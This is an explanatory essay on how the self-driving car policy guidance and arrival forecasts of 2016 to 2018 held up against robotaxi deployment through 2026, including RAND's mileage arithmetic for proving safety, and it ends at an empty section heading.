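# How the self-driving car policy advice of 2016 to 2018 aged, and what AI policymakers can learn from it

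## What did the policy documents of 2016 to 2018 say, and how can they be judged now?

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle (AV), is a vehicle whose software does the whole driving task at least some of the time. Between 2016 and 2018, governments, think tanks and associations of city planners published a large body of advice on how to regulate AVs, and most of the writers expected to see them on ordinary roads within a few years. Driverless cars, meaning cars with nobody on board to take over, did come, but mostly in the mid-2020s and mostly as taxis that companies run in cities they choose. Much of the advice thus rested on a mistaken timetable, but that alone does not make it bad advice. Judging it takes some knowledge of the cars, American vehicle law and the documents themselves.

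### The cars and the law they entered

Nearly all the writers took their vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering standards body that sorts driving software into six levels. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted the scale, which in outline runs like this:

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the driving |
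| 1 | Sometimes helps with part of the driving, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Carries out some of the driving, typically steering and speed together | Watches the road the whole time and does the rest |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | Stands ready to take back control on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not take over while those conditions last |
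| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The line that matters for policy is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 3 the software takes over watching the road. The department used the term "highly automated vehicle" only for Level 3 and above. A level applies to a driving function, not the whole car, so one vehicle can have a Level 2 system for the freeway and a Level 4 system for parking.

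A level means little without the operational design domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to drive itself. A shuttle that circles a parking lot at walking pace and a taxi that serves a whole city at night can both be Level 4. At the edge of its domain, the vehicle has to either hand over to a driver who is ready or reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping outside the traffic lane.

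Self-certification, an unusual feature of American vehicle law, shaped what the federal government wrote about self-driving cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles, but under a 1966 statute carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet them. No official approves a model before it goes on sale. Afterward, NHTSA buys cars from dealerships, tests those where a failure would do the most harm, and can order a recall for a dangerous defect even if no standard covers it.

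The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that a self-driving car of conventional design that met existing standards faced no specific federal barrier to sale, whatever its software did. But an unconventional design, such as a car without a steering wheel, might violate standards written for human drivers, and its maker would then need an exemption. The usual exemption let a company sell up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year, for two years at a time, if it could show that they were as safe overall as compliant ones.

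States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. They may also inspect cars. Where NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law preempts, or overrides, any state standard that is not identical. In 2016 this put little limit on state rules for driving software, because NHTSA had no standard for it.

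This division works as long as the vehicle and the driver are separate, but software that drives is both. The department recognized the problem in 2016, when it wrote that its oversight of equipment would come to include something like "licensing" a non-human driver. It suggested that states might treat the system as the "driver" under traffic law, but strongly encouraged them to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. Many states had already begun legislating. *Beyond Speculation* (Lewis, Rogers and Turner 2017), an action plan from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, counted thirty-nine states that had proposed or enacted AV laws by April 2017. Thirteen had enacted them, and the laws had little in common: Florida's merely defined AVs and permitted their operation, North Dakota's ordered a study, and Michigan's allowed tests on public roads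 with no driver.

### The documents

The U.S. Department of Transportation issued the 2016 policy under Secretary Anthony Foxx. Its September 20 press release, *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016), described the policy as a move away from the usual practice of enforcing standards after sale, saying that such standards take many years to write and tend to arrive once a technology is already common. To move quickly, the department issued nonbinding guidance instead of a regulation. Foxx wrote in the policy's introduction that the department did not intend to write "the final word", and the department promised a revision within about a year and roughly annual ones after that.

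One of the policy's four parts was guidance for companies, built around a letter they would send to NHTSA covering fifteen topics, from cybersecurity and crash protection to privacy and ethics. The company would mark beside each topic whether it met the guidance, did not meet it, or considered it inapplicable, and a named officer would sign. The department wanted the letter four months before road tests of a new feature began, and another after any significant update. All this was voluntary, though the department said it might become compulsory later.

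The second part, a model policy for states, recommended that each state name a lead agency, set up a committee, require an application before road tests, and ask for proof that the tester could pay at least $5 million in damages. In the third part, NHTSA explained the powers it already had and promised to use them faster. It would answer simple questions about what a standard meant in sixty days and decide simple exemption requests in six months. Such decisions had often taken years.

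The last part listed powers that NHTSA might acquire. These included government approval before sale, which would replace or supplement self-certification; authority to order an immediate stop to an imminent hazard; exemptions for 5,000 vehicles a year over five years; and rules that expire unless the agency renews them. The department deliberately neither advocated nor opposed any of these, so it would be unfair to judge it as if it had recommended or rejected approval before sale.

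In September 2017, under a new administration and a new secretary, Elaine Chao, the U.S. Department of Transportation replaced its 2016 policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The new document cut the list of topics from fifteen to twelve, dropping privacy, ethics and registration. Instead of sending the regulator a letter, a company could publish a voluntary safety self-assessment describing how it dealt with the remaining topics. The department said that it could not compel companies to write one and that they did not need to delay testing for it.

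Several of these changes match complaints that Lewis and colleagues had collected from industry that spring. Companies objected to including Level 2 systems already on the road, feared for their trade secrets, and worried that states would turn the voluntary letter into a legal requirement. The 2017 guidance covered only Levels 3 to 5, told companies to leave out confidential business information, and strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into law. The department also asked states to look for old rules that would block AVs by accident, such as a requirement to keep one hand on the wheel.

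The U.S. Department of Transportation released *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* (2018), usually known as Automated Vehicles 3.0, on October 4, 2018. It supplemented the 2017 guidance without replacing it, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* (2018) noted. It also extended the coverage to trucks, buses and the roads themselves, at every level of automation from 1 to 5. The department committed to interpreting "driver" in its own rules as a term that may include an automated system. In 2016 it had treated guidance as a quick first step that might lead to regulation. By 2018 it held that the right approach began with removing barriers and with voluntary guidance, "rather than regulations that could stifle innovation."

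Congress meanwhile considered two bills, neither of which became law. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, the next month. Both would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of AVs and steeply raised the cap on exemptions, to as many as 100,000 vehicles a year in the House version.

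Outside government, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, produced the most technical work. Its guide for policymakers, published in 2014 and revised in 2016, proposed allowing AVs once they drive better than the average human. A 2016 RAND report examined how many test miles it would take to prove that, and a 2017 report examined how many lives might be lost by waiting for near-perfect cars. Lewis and colleagues at Eno wanted Congress to let NHTSA certify automated systems, to charge AVs by the mile, and to support aligning state liability law with how the driver and the software divide the work of driving.

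Abroad, policy work focused more on responsibility. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules, including that protecting people comes before protecting property and that software may not choose between potential victims by age or sex. The United Kingdom went furthest toward binding law with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, which requires the insurer to pay the victim of a crash that an AV causes while driving itself, and allows it to then recover the money from whoever was at fault. City planners worried instead that AVs would fill the streets. In 2017, the National Association of City Transportation Officials, whose members are North American city transport departments, published a *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism* that put walking, cycling and public transport ahead of private cars.

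Some people at the time saw that timing was the weak point of the policy advice. In the law review article *Autonomous Vehicles*, Carp (2018) described a "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to outrun the law, and sorted the usual responses into slowing the technology down, declining to regulate, and trying to write rules for an unknown future. Carp thought each of these could hamper the adoption of AVs and argued for rules designed from the outset to change. Lewis and colleagues warned agencies to be careful about large investments because of the hype. Such warnings were not rare, but they appeared alongside recommendations that assumed the cars would arrive soon.

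### A test for old advice

The documents contain both predictions about what will arrive, when, and in what form, and recommendations about what somebody should do. The two often appear in the same sentence. In 2016 the department predicted that AVs would develop with "remarkable speed" and recommended answering companies' legal questions faster. The failure of the prediction does not by itself make the recommendation foolish.

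Predictions are the easier of the two to judge, provided that we check what form the technology took as well as when it arrived. Lewis and colleagues recalled an earlier disappointment. In 1991 Congress authorized $650 million to develop cars that would drive themselves on an automated highway, guided by sensors and hardware in the road. In 1997 a test fleet covered 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego while the operators kept their hands and feet off the controls. The demonstration worked, but nobody equipped the millions of miles of road that the scheme needed, and when the technology came back it was in the vehicle instead. A forecaster in 1997 could have been right that self-driving cars were coming and still have put money into roads instead of vehicles.

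A recommendation can be judged by imagining that a government adopted it in 2016, 2017 or 2018 and asking how it would have turned out in two scenarios. In the early scenario, driverless cars reach ordinary roads around 2020, as many of the writers expected. In the late scenario, they arrive in the mid-2020s, as they actually did. A recommendation held up if, in both scenarios, adopting it would have done more good than what the government would otherwise have done with the same money, staff and political effort. This comparison is needed because nearly any recommendation does somebody some good.

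This test is stricter than asking whether the advice was reasonable at the time. Suppose a rule would have brought a gain of ten in the early world and a loss of one in the late world. An official who thought the two equally likely would have expected a gain of four and a half and been right to adopt the rule, but it would not have held up, because it did harm in the late world. The test identifies advice that an official could have followed without any view about the date, which is more useful to anyone facing the same uncertainty again.

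The advice on road markings is easy to judge, and it held up, because good markings are useful whether AVs arrive early or late. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation encouraged states to standardize and maintain their signs, signals and lane markings, both to help AVs and to protect human drivers, who would be on the roads "for years to come". In a state that took this advice, clear lanes would have been ready for AVs' cameras if the cars came early, and would have helped human drivers and the lane-centering systems already on sale if they came late. Lewis and colleagues made the same recommendation, but noted that many cities and states could barely pay for the roads they had.

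One part of the advice on road upkeep does depend on when self-driving cars arrive. In its 2017 guidance, the U.S. Department of Transportation added that repairs which seem minor for human drivers may deserve a higher priority once vehicles use machine vision to find their lane. A state that in 2017 put such repairs ahead of work that human drivers needed more would have paid early for a benefit that, in most places, had still not arrived years later. This reordering probably fails the test that ordinary upkeep passes, which is a reason to judge each part of a recommendation separately.

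There is also more evidence about the late arrival of self-driving cars, because it happened and there are records of it. The effects of an early arrival have to be inferred, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

A recommendation that nobody adopted is even harder to judge. Government approval before sale never became federal practice for AVs, so there is no record of whether it would have caught dangerous cars or just delayed safe ones. Such a proposal can be judged only by looking at places or industries that did something similar, and the comparison is often loose. When NHTSA asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its approval system, the FAA replied that it deals with a handful of manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers bring out models every year. Partial adoption raises a similar problem. The signed letter of 2016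 became the optional self-assessment of 2017, and the results of the self-assessments are weak evidence of how the letters would have worked.

Some advice is also too vague to fail the test. In both 2016 and 2017 the department told states to consider how to allocate liability after a crash. That was sensible however the technology developed, but it left the states to solve the whole problem. Such a recommendation passes the test but deserves little credit. The British insurance rule deserves more because it specified who pays and in what order, so it could have proved wrong.

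## What arrived, and when, compared with what was forecast?

Most forecasts from 2016 to 2018 gave a year for the arrival of self-driving cars. They could be wrong about the date, the form in which the cars would arrive, or how fast they would spread afterward. Some forecasters who missed the date by years were right about the form.

### The forecasts

Carmakers made the most specific promises. In August 2016 Ford said that within five years it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road, first for ride-hailing and later for sale to consumers (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Its website described a Level 4 vehicle working "within geo-fenced areas", or inside a boundary drawn on a map. General Motors (GM) planned to move sooner. In January 2018 it asked NHTSA for permission to deploy cars without manual controls, and Korosec (2018) reported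 in *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* that it was preparing a robotaxi service by 2019.

Tesla went further in October 2016, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that every car the company was then building had the hardware for Level 5 (Fehrenbacher, 2016). Musk also told reporters that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York "without the need for a single touch", a goal he felt "pretty good" about, according to *Inverse*. SupplyChainBrain's *Tesla Challenges Regulators to Catch up to Driverless Car Technology* (2016) reported that other carmakers were saying driverless cars could be ready for sale in three to five years.

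In September 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years (Krisher, 2016) and that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Kokalitcheva, 2016). *The End of Car Ownership*, a 2017 slide deck by Castor, Lyft's director of transportation policy, forecast one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, agreed in March 2018 to take up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars could serve a million trips a day, and The Columbian reported that they would be delivered from 2020 to 2022. Uber had plans for up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos, according to The Robot Report.

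The boldest forecast came from the think tank RethinkX. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving AVs, 95 percent of the passenger miles Americans travel would be in "on-demand autonomous electric vehicles owned by fleets, not individuals." The number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million to 44 million. They reasoned that a taxi that drives itself all day spreads its purchase price over far more miles than a family car does, so in their model a ride would cost between a quarter and a tenth as much per mile as buying a new car. They called the outcome inevitable. Business Fleet pointed out at the time that Moody's and IHS Automotive expected slower adoption.

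Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organization, was much more cautious. Mobility Lab covered Litman's early projections in a 2015 article titled *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds*. In the 2018 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman saw "good reasons to be skeptical" that AVs would displace most human driving by 2030. In the April 2026 edition, Litman estimates that half of new vehicles will be autonomous no earlier than 2045, and half of all vehicles no earlier than 2060.

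The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every New Year since, most recently in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Most set a "no earlier than" date. He predicted that a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2021. Ten major cities would have such services no earlier than 2025, and fifty of the hundred biggest no earlier than 2028. A taxi that could pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032.

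### What happened

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Waymo starts driving in Arizona with nobody in the front seat |
| December 2018 | Waymo opens a paid taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo offers rides with no driver to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs |
| August 2022 | The Chinese company Baidu gets permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing |
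| October 2022 | Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen financed, closes |
| October 2023 | California suspends the driverless permits of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
| December 2024 | GM ends Cruise's robotaxi business |
| Spring 2025 | Aurora starts hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks without a driver |
| June 2025 | Tesla opens a small taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat |
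| September 2025 | Zoox, which Amazon owns, offers free rides in Las Vegas in a vehicle with no steering wheel |
| September 2026 | Waymo reaches 14 American cities |

Waymo dominates robotaxi service in the United States in late 2026. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, bringing its total to 14 cities (Holt 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). At first it gradually admitted riders from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a car (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). At the end of October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

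The other American services are far smaller. Brooks recounts that in 2025 Tesla started with about 30 cars in Austin, promised 500 there by the end of the year, and then cut the promise to doubling the fleet. In mid-2026 his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still described Tesla's taxis as having a human driver on board or following in a chase car. Zoox had expanded its area in San Francisco but, by Brooks's account, was not really open to the public. Driverless trucks have also had a halting start. Within weeks of its launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

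China's fleets grew alongside Waymo's. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* counted commercial driverless taxis in more than 20 cities worldwide.

### How the date was wrong

On a narrow reading, the forecasts were nearly right about the date. Ford promised a Level 4 taxi inside a mapped boundary for 2021, and by October 2020 members of the public could ride in one near Phoenix, though it was run by Waymo rather than Ford.

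Companies mostly failed to do what they had said they would do. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and he scores all of them as failures. Brooks is strict. For example, he has refused to call a taxi driverless if staff in a control room can step in. But most of the promises would fail a looser standard too. No Tesla drove across the country in 2017 without a person touching the controls, and GM did not open a robotaxi service in 2019.

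Forecasts of vehicle numbers were the furthest off. Waymo was due to have up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022. In May 2025 it had 1,500 and had stopped taking deliveries, though it and a contractor were fitting out another 2,000 in Arizona. Its whole fleet had at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, according to a breakdown by city that *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) took from Bloomberg.

Waymo does not publish a running count of its rides nationwide, so the total has to be estimated. Herger's guess of about four million a month starts from too high a figure, 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in all of California, including Los Angeles, in September 2026. A little over 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars were in California. If the cars elsewhere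 were equally busy, Waymo gave about 2.7 million rides that month, or 90,000 a day. That is roughly a tenth of the million a day that the Jaguar deal had promised for the early 2020s. At that rate, Waymo would take about thirty years to give the billion rides that Lyft expected in 2025 alone.

RethinkX's 2030 date has not passed yet, but its forecast can no longer come true. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026. Scaled up to the whole fleet in the same way, that is about 240 million miles a year, while American vehicles cover more than three trillion. The share is below a hundredth of one percent, and RethinkX forecast 95 percent by 2030. Even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year until then, the share would be around a tenth of one percent. Arbib and Seba counted their ten years from regulatory approval, but self-certification involves no such approval,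 so the period had no clear start.

### How the form was wrong

The forecasters disagreed about whether households would own the cars. Carmakers predicted that most consumers would start buying autonomous vehicles by 2025, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*. Musk also bet on private ownership. Zimmer replied that the change would "not occur primarily through individually owned cars", as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* reported. Zimmer, Ford and RethinkX were right about this. Driverless cars arrived in fleets that companies own, clean, charge and dispatch within areas they choose.

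The operating areas in Herger's list total about 1,600 square miles, roughly 0.05% of the country's land. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects driver assistance to remain the norm in private cars through 2035 and beyond, and large robotaxi fleets to operate only in select cities for the next decade.

Almost no forecast mentioned that people would still be helping the cars remotely. By Brooks's count, Waymo relies on three groups: agents who talk to passengers, staff who can tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers who go out to shut doors left open. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. California's data suggest they do so much less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per thousand miles, about one every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while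 the car kept moving, so contact could be more frequent. Either way, the cars differ from the ones companies described in 2016 and are more independent than Brooks assumed.

### How the pace was wrong

Arbib and Seba expected adoption to follow an S-curve, slow at first and then very fast. Waymo's growth has followed the first two-thirds of that curve, but at a tiny fraction of the scale they predicted.

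By July 2018, Waymo's cars had driven 8 million miles in nine years, most of them with a person at the wheel, and were adding 25,000 a day (Segarra, 2018, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Have Traveled 8 Million Miles on Public Roads*). In the third quarter of 2026, the California fleet alone drove about 360,000 miles a day with nobody at the wheel, covering about four times as many miles in three months as Waymo had in those first nine years. Steady growth between the two dates would have been 40 to 50 percent a year. In the last of those years, California's mileage nearly doubled.

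Waymo's rides and cities also grew slowly at first and then quickly. Waymo took almost four years after its public driverless launch to reach 100,000 paid rides a week, in August 2024, and eight more months to reach 250,000. It served three cities at the end of 2024, five at the end of 2025, and 14 by September 2026. Even close observers underestimated this growth. In mid-2026, Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten major cities by the end of the year, but it passed that number within weeks.

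One likely reason is that most of the work on the first city does not have to be repeated for the tenth. Another is that Waymo had the money to expand. Brooks notes that it raised $5.6 billion to pay for its 2025 expansion, and that every American company to deploy these taxis had the backing of a very large company.

Waymo's recent rapid growth has been uneven, though. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July. California rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter to the third, possibly as a result. September rides were a record, 50 percent above the year before, but the weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the peak of the previous April. Nearly all the recent growth has therefore come from new territory, while growth has slowed in the cities where Waymo has operated longest.

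### Why the forecasts missed

By 2018 people knew that a car could drive itself, and Waymo was already running cars with nobody in the front seat. The mistake was to treat this as most of the job, when cars still had to do it reliably, for any passenger and whatever turned up in the road. An earlier generation had made much the same mistake after the 1997 demonstration in San Diego.

In the third quarter of 2026, about 96 of every 100 Waymo rides in California went without a stop for remote help, which would make an excellent demonstration. But the drive Musk forecast from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles, and at Waymo's 2026 rate of stops, a car would need help about fourteen times on the way. The estimate is crude because city streets are harder than interstates, but it gives a sense of how far "without a single touch" was from what anyone could do in 2017.

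Rare situations are hard because there are so many kinds of them, and because a large fleet can meet the same one all at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car requested human confirmation of what it had detected before moving, a precaution Waymo had added when its fleet was small. There were so many requests that the staff fell behind, and cars stood waiting in intersections until Waymo paused the service. Even a long test of a single car would not have revealed this problem.

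Incentives also encouraged optimism. Litman observes that most optimistic predictions come from people with a financial interest in the industry. Style Magazine's *Meet the Cruise AV* (2018) carried GM's announcement of a car with no pedals "when it goes on the road in 2019". The announcement was part of a sales effort as well as a forecast. Such promises help a company recruit engineers and attract investors, and none of them came with a probability. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, though, because RethinkX had no cars to sell, and Ford spent heavily on Argo AI, which suggests that its managers believed what they were saying.

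RethinkX chose the wrong comparison. Arbib and Seba complained that mainstream analysts had underestimated solar panels and mobile phones, and they expected cars to spread in the same way. Litman objects that cars cost more, last longer and face more regulation than phones, and that phone failures are rarely fatal. He based his projections on the record of earlier vehicle technologies, which have usually taken decades to spread through the fleet.

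### Who came closest

Brooks has the strongest claim to having got the dates right. The first limited services came around 2021 and ten cities came after 2025, as predicted. But a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes early, which makes Brooks's record look better than a list of plain forecasts would. Brooks also clearly missed one forecast, which ruled out a taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, eight years ahead of the prediction, but declined to call this a failure because humans remained in the loop. In mid-2026, however, Brooks agreed to count services with remote helpers when judging the forecast about fifty cities, where the looser rule did not hurt the prediction. Under the same rule, the 2032 forecast was wrong.

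The fifty-city forecast will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than Brooks suggests. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would have to quintuple from ten cities in 2027 to reach fifty. Starting from 14, it would have to grow about three and a half times, and it nearly tripled in the first eight months of 2026.

Litman may prove right about private cars, but nobody will know before the 2040s, and the projections were a poor guide to taxis. A city official who read the headline about 2060 in 2015 would have seen no reason to hurry, yet five years later driverless taxis were carrying the public in Arizona. Even in 2026, Litman expects affluent people who cannot drive to begin travelling independently in the 2030s, while Waymo already carries older and blind riders, though only in its 14 cities.

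Some skeptics also declared victory too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that doubters of robotaxis had felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered Cruise's cars off the streets a few months earlier. Waymo's cars stayed on the streets, and within three years they were in 14 cities.

No forecaster in this group was right about all three of the date, the form and the pace. The form was the easiest to predict because it followed from facts known in 2016. Expensive equipment pays off sooner in a car that works all day, and a company that dispatches its own cars can keep them away from roads and weather that they handle badly. Castor pitched this to developers in slides that offered to send out cars only where there was the "highest confidence in routes and conditions." The date depended on how many rare situations were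 left to solve, which nobody could count in 2016.

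## Could anyone show that the cars were safe enough?

The main argument for self-driving cars was that they would crash less often than people do. In its 2016 policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation noted that 35,092 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error". The 94 percent figure did not show that removing the human driver would prevent most crashes, though readers could easily conclude that it did, and for several years nobody had the data to test the idea.

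### The 94 percent figure

The figure came from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which NHTSA investigators examined several thousand crashes between 2005 and 2007. They gave each crash a "critical reason". According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, they assigned that reason to the driver when the driver had the last chance to avoid the crash. For example, if a car slid off a wet, unlit bend with no warning sign, the investigators could attribute the crash to a driver going too fast, although a sign or a better road surface might also have prevented it. NHTSA warned that its figure "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

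Officials soon dropped that caution. In the press release for the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2016 policy, NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, described 94 percent of crashes as "caused by a human choice or error". In 2017 the department called human error "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes", although the survey had not singled out fatal crashes. That July an NHTSA official, Jack Danielson, made a similar claim about serious crashes to a congressional committee, as Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) pointed out.

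Safety groups spent years asking the department to stop using the figure. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates major accidents, called NHTSA's continued use of it "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She objected that crashes also have causes in the vehicle, the road and the way agencies oversee both, and that blaming the driver gives everyone else an excuse. By the end of the month NHTSA had removed the figure from its materials, and Homendy explained her objection in Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022).

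Even with an accurate figure for human error, policymakers would not have known how many crashes AVs would prevent, because software also makes mistakes and AVs share the road with people who still make them.

### How many miles a proof takes

The obvious alternative was to drive the cars and count the crashes. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that the cars were safe enough.

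Suppose that a fleet has a true rate of F deaths per mile. The chance of covering one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. When deaths are rare, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn). A fleet as dangerous as F will therefore sometimes build up a long clean record by luck. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the record must be so long that luck would produce it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

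n = −ln(1 − C) / F

There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and if there were a single death, they would need to drive even farther.

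Safety is easiest to demonstrate when a fleet has a clean record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20 percent, and to show that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers. The second calculation allows an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
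|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no such event on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20 percent, if it is near the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. If H is the human rate and A is the fraction by which the cars improve on it, the formula simplifies to:

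n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

The 6.2 comes from the chosen confidence level and chance of detecting a real improvement. Because A is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. For deaths, proving a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles, a 20 percent improvement takes 11 billion, and a 50 percent improvement takes a little over one billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release. They also wanted other evidence, such as simulations, tests of particular driving situations and pilot studies, and they wanted regulation that would change as the evidence came in.

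Critics questioned the calculation's inputs more than its logic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet had only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of 100,000 is a commercial one, so the cars would still be released before they were proven safe. The blog Driverless Future objected that the calculation used deaths instead of fatal crashes, which can each kill several people. Counting fatal crashes lowers the rate for human drivers and raises the required mileage by about a tenth.

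Paddock did go too far when she said in a public statement, carried by Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. Her claim holds for deaths, and for cars only slightly better than human drivers. But by RAND's own formula, if a fleet has 55 percent fewer reported crashes than human drivers, less than 10 million miles is enough to prove the difference.

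### How safe is safe enough to start?

If AVs can't be proven safe before release, regulators have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND addressed part of this problem in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared allowing AVs on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

Their model takes a user's assumptions about how much people will drive, how fast conventional cars will improve, how quickly AVs will spread, and how safe AVs will be at first and later. It then calculates deaths each year with and without AVs. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress, it does not predict any of these inputs. They ran 500 scenarios, two of which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out in detail:

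| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Safety later | About 90 percent better by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80 percent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reported that early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in nearly all of them. Cars that go on sale in 2020 have a twenty-year head start in replacing human drivers over cars that go on sale in 2040, which do not catch up even though buyers adopt them faster.

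The result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when the public uses them. In the table, cars on the road become nearly perfect by 2035, while cars kept off it take until 2040. If developers could improve the cars as quickly with a small test fleet and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer deaths. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and that the right threshold was therefore probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse worked on Google's self-driving car project and later co-founded Nuro, an AV company. RAND disclosed this and said that it did not influence the work.

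A more practical weakness of the 10 percent threshold is that an official who adopted it in 2017 could not have told whether any car met it. By the formula in *Driving to safety*, the other RAND study, showing that cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, and showing that they have 10 percent fewer reported crashes takes about 290 million. Kalra and Groves themselves said that nobody had an accepted method for finding out whether a car met the threshold.

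### What the crash records show

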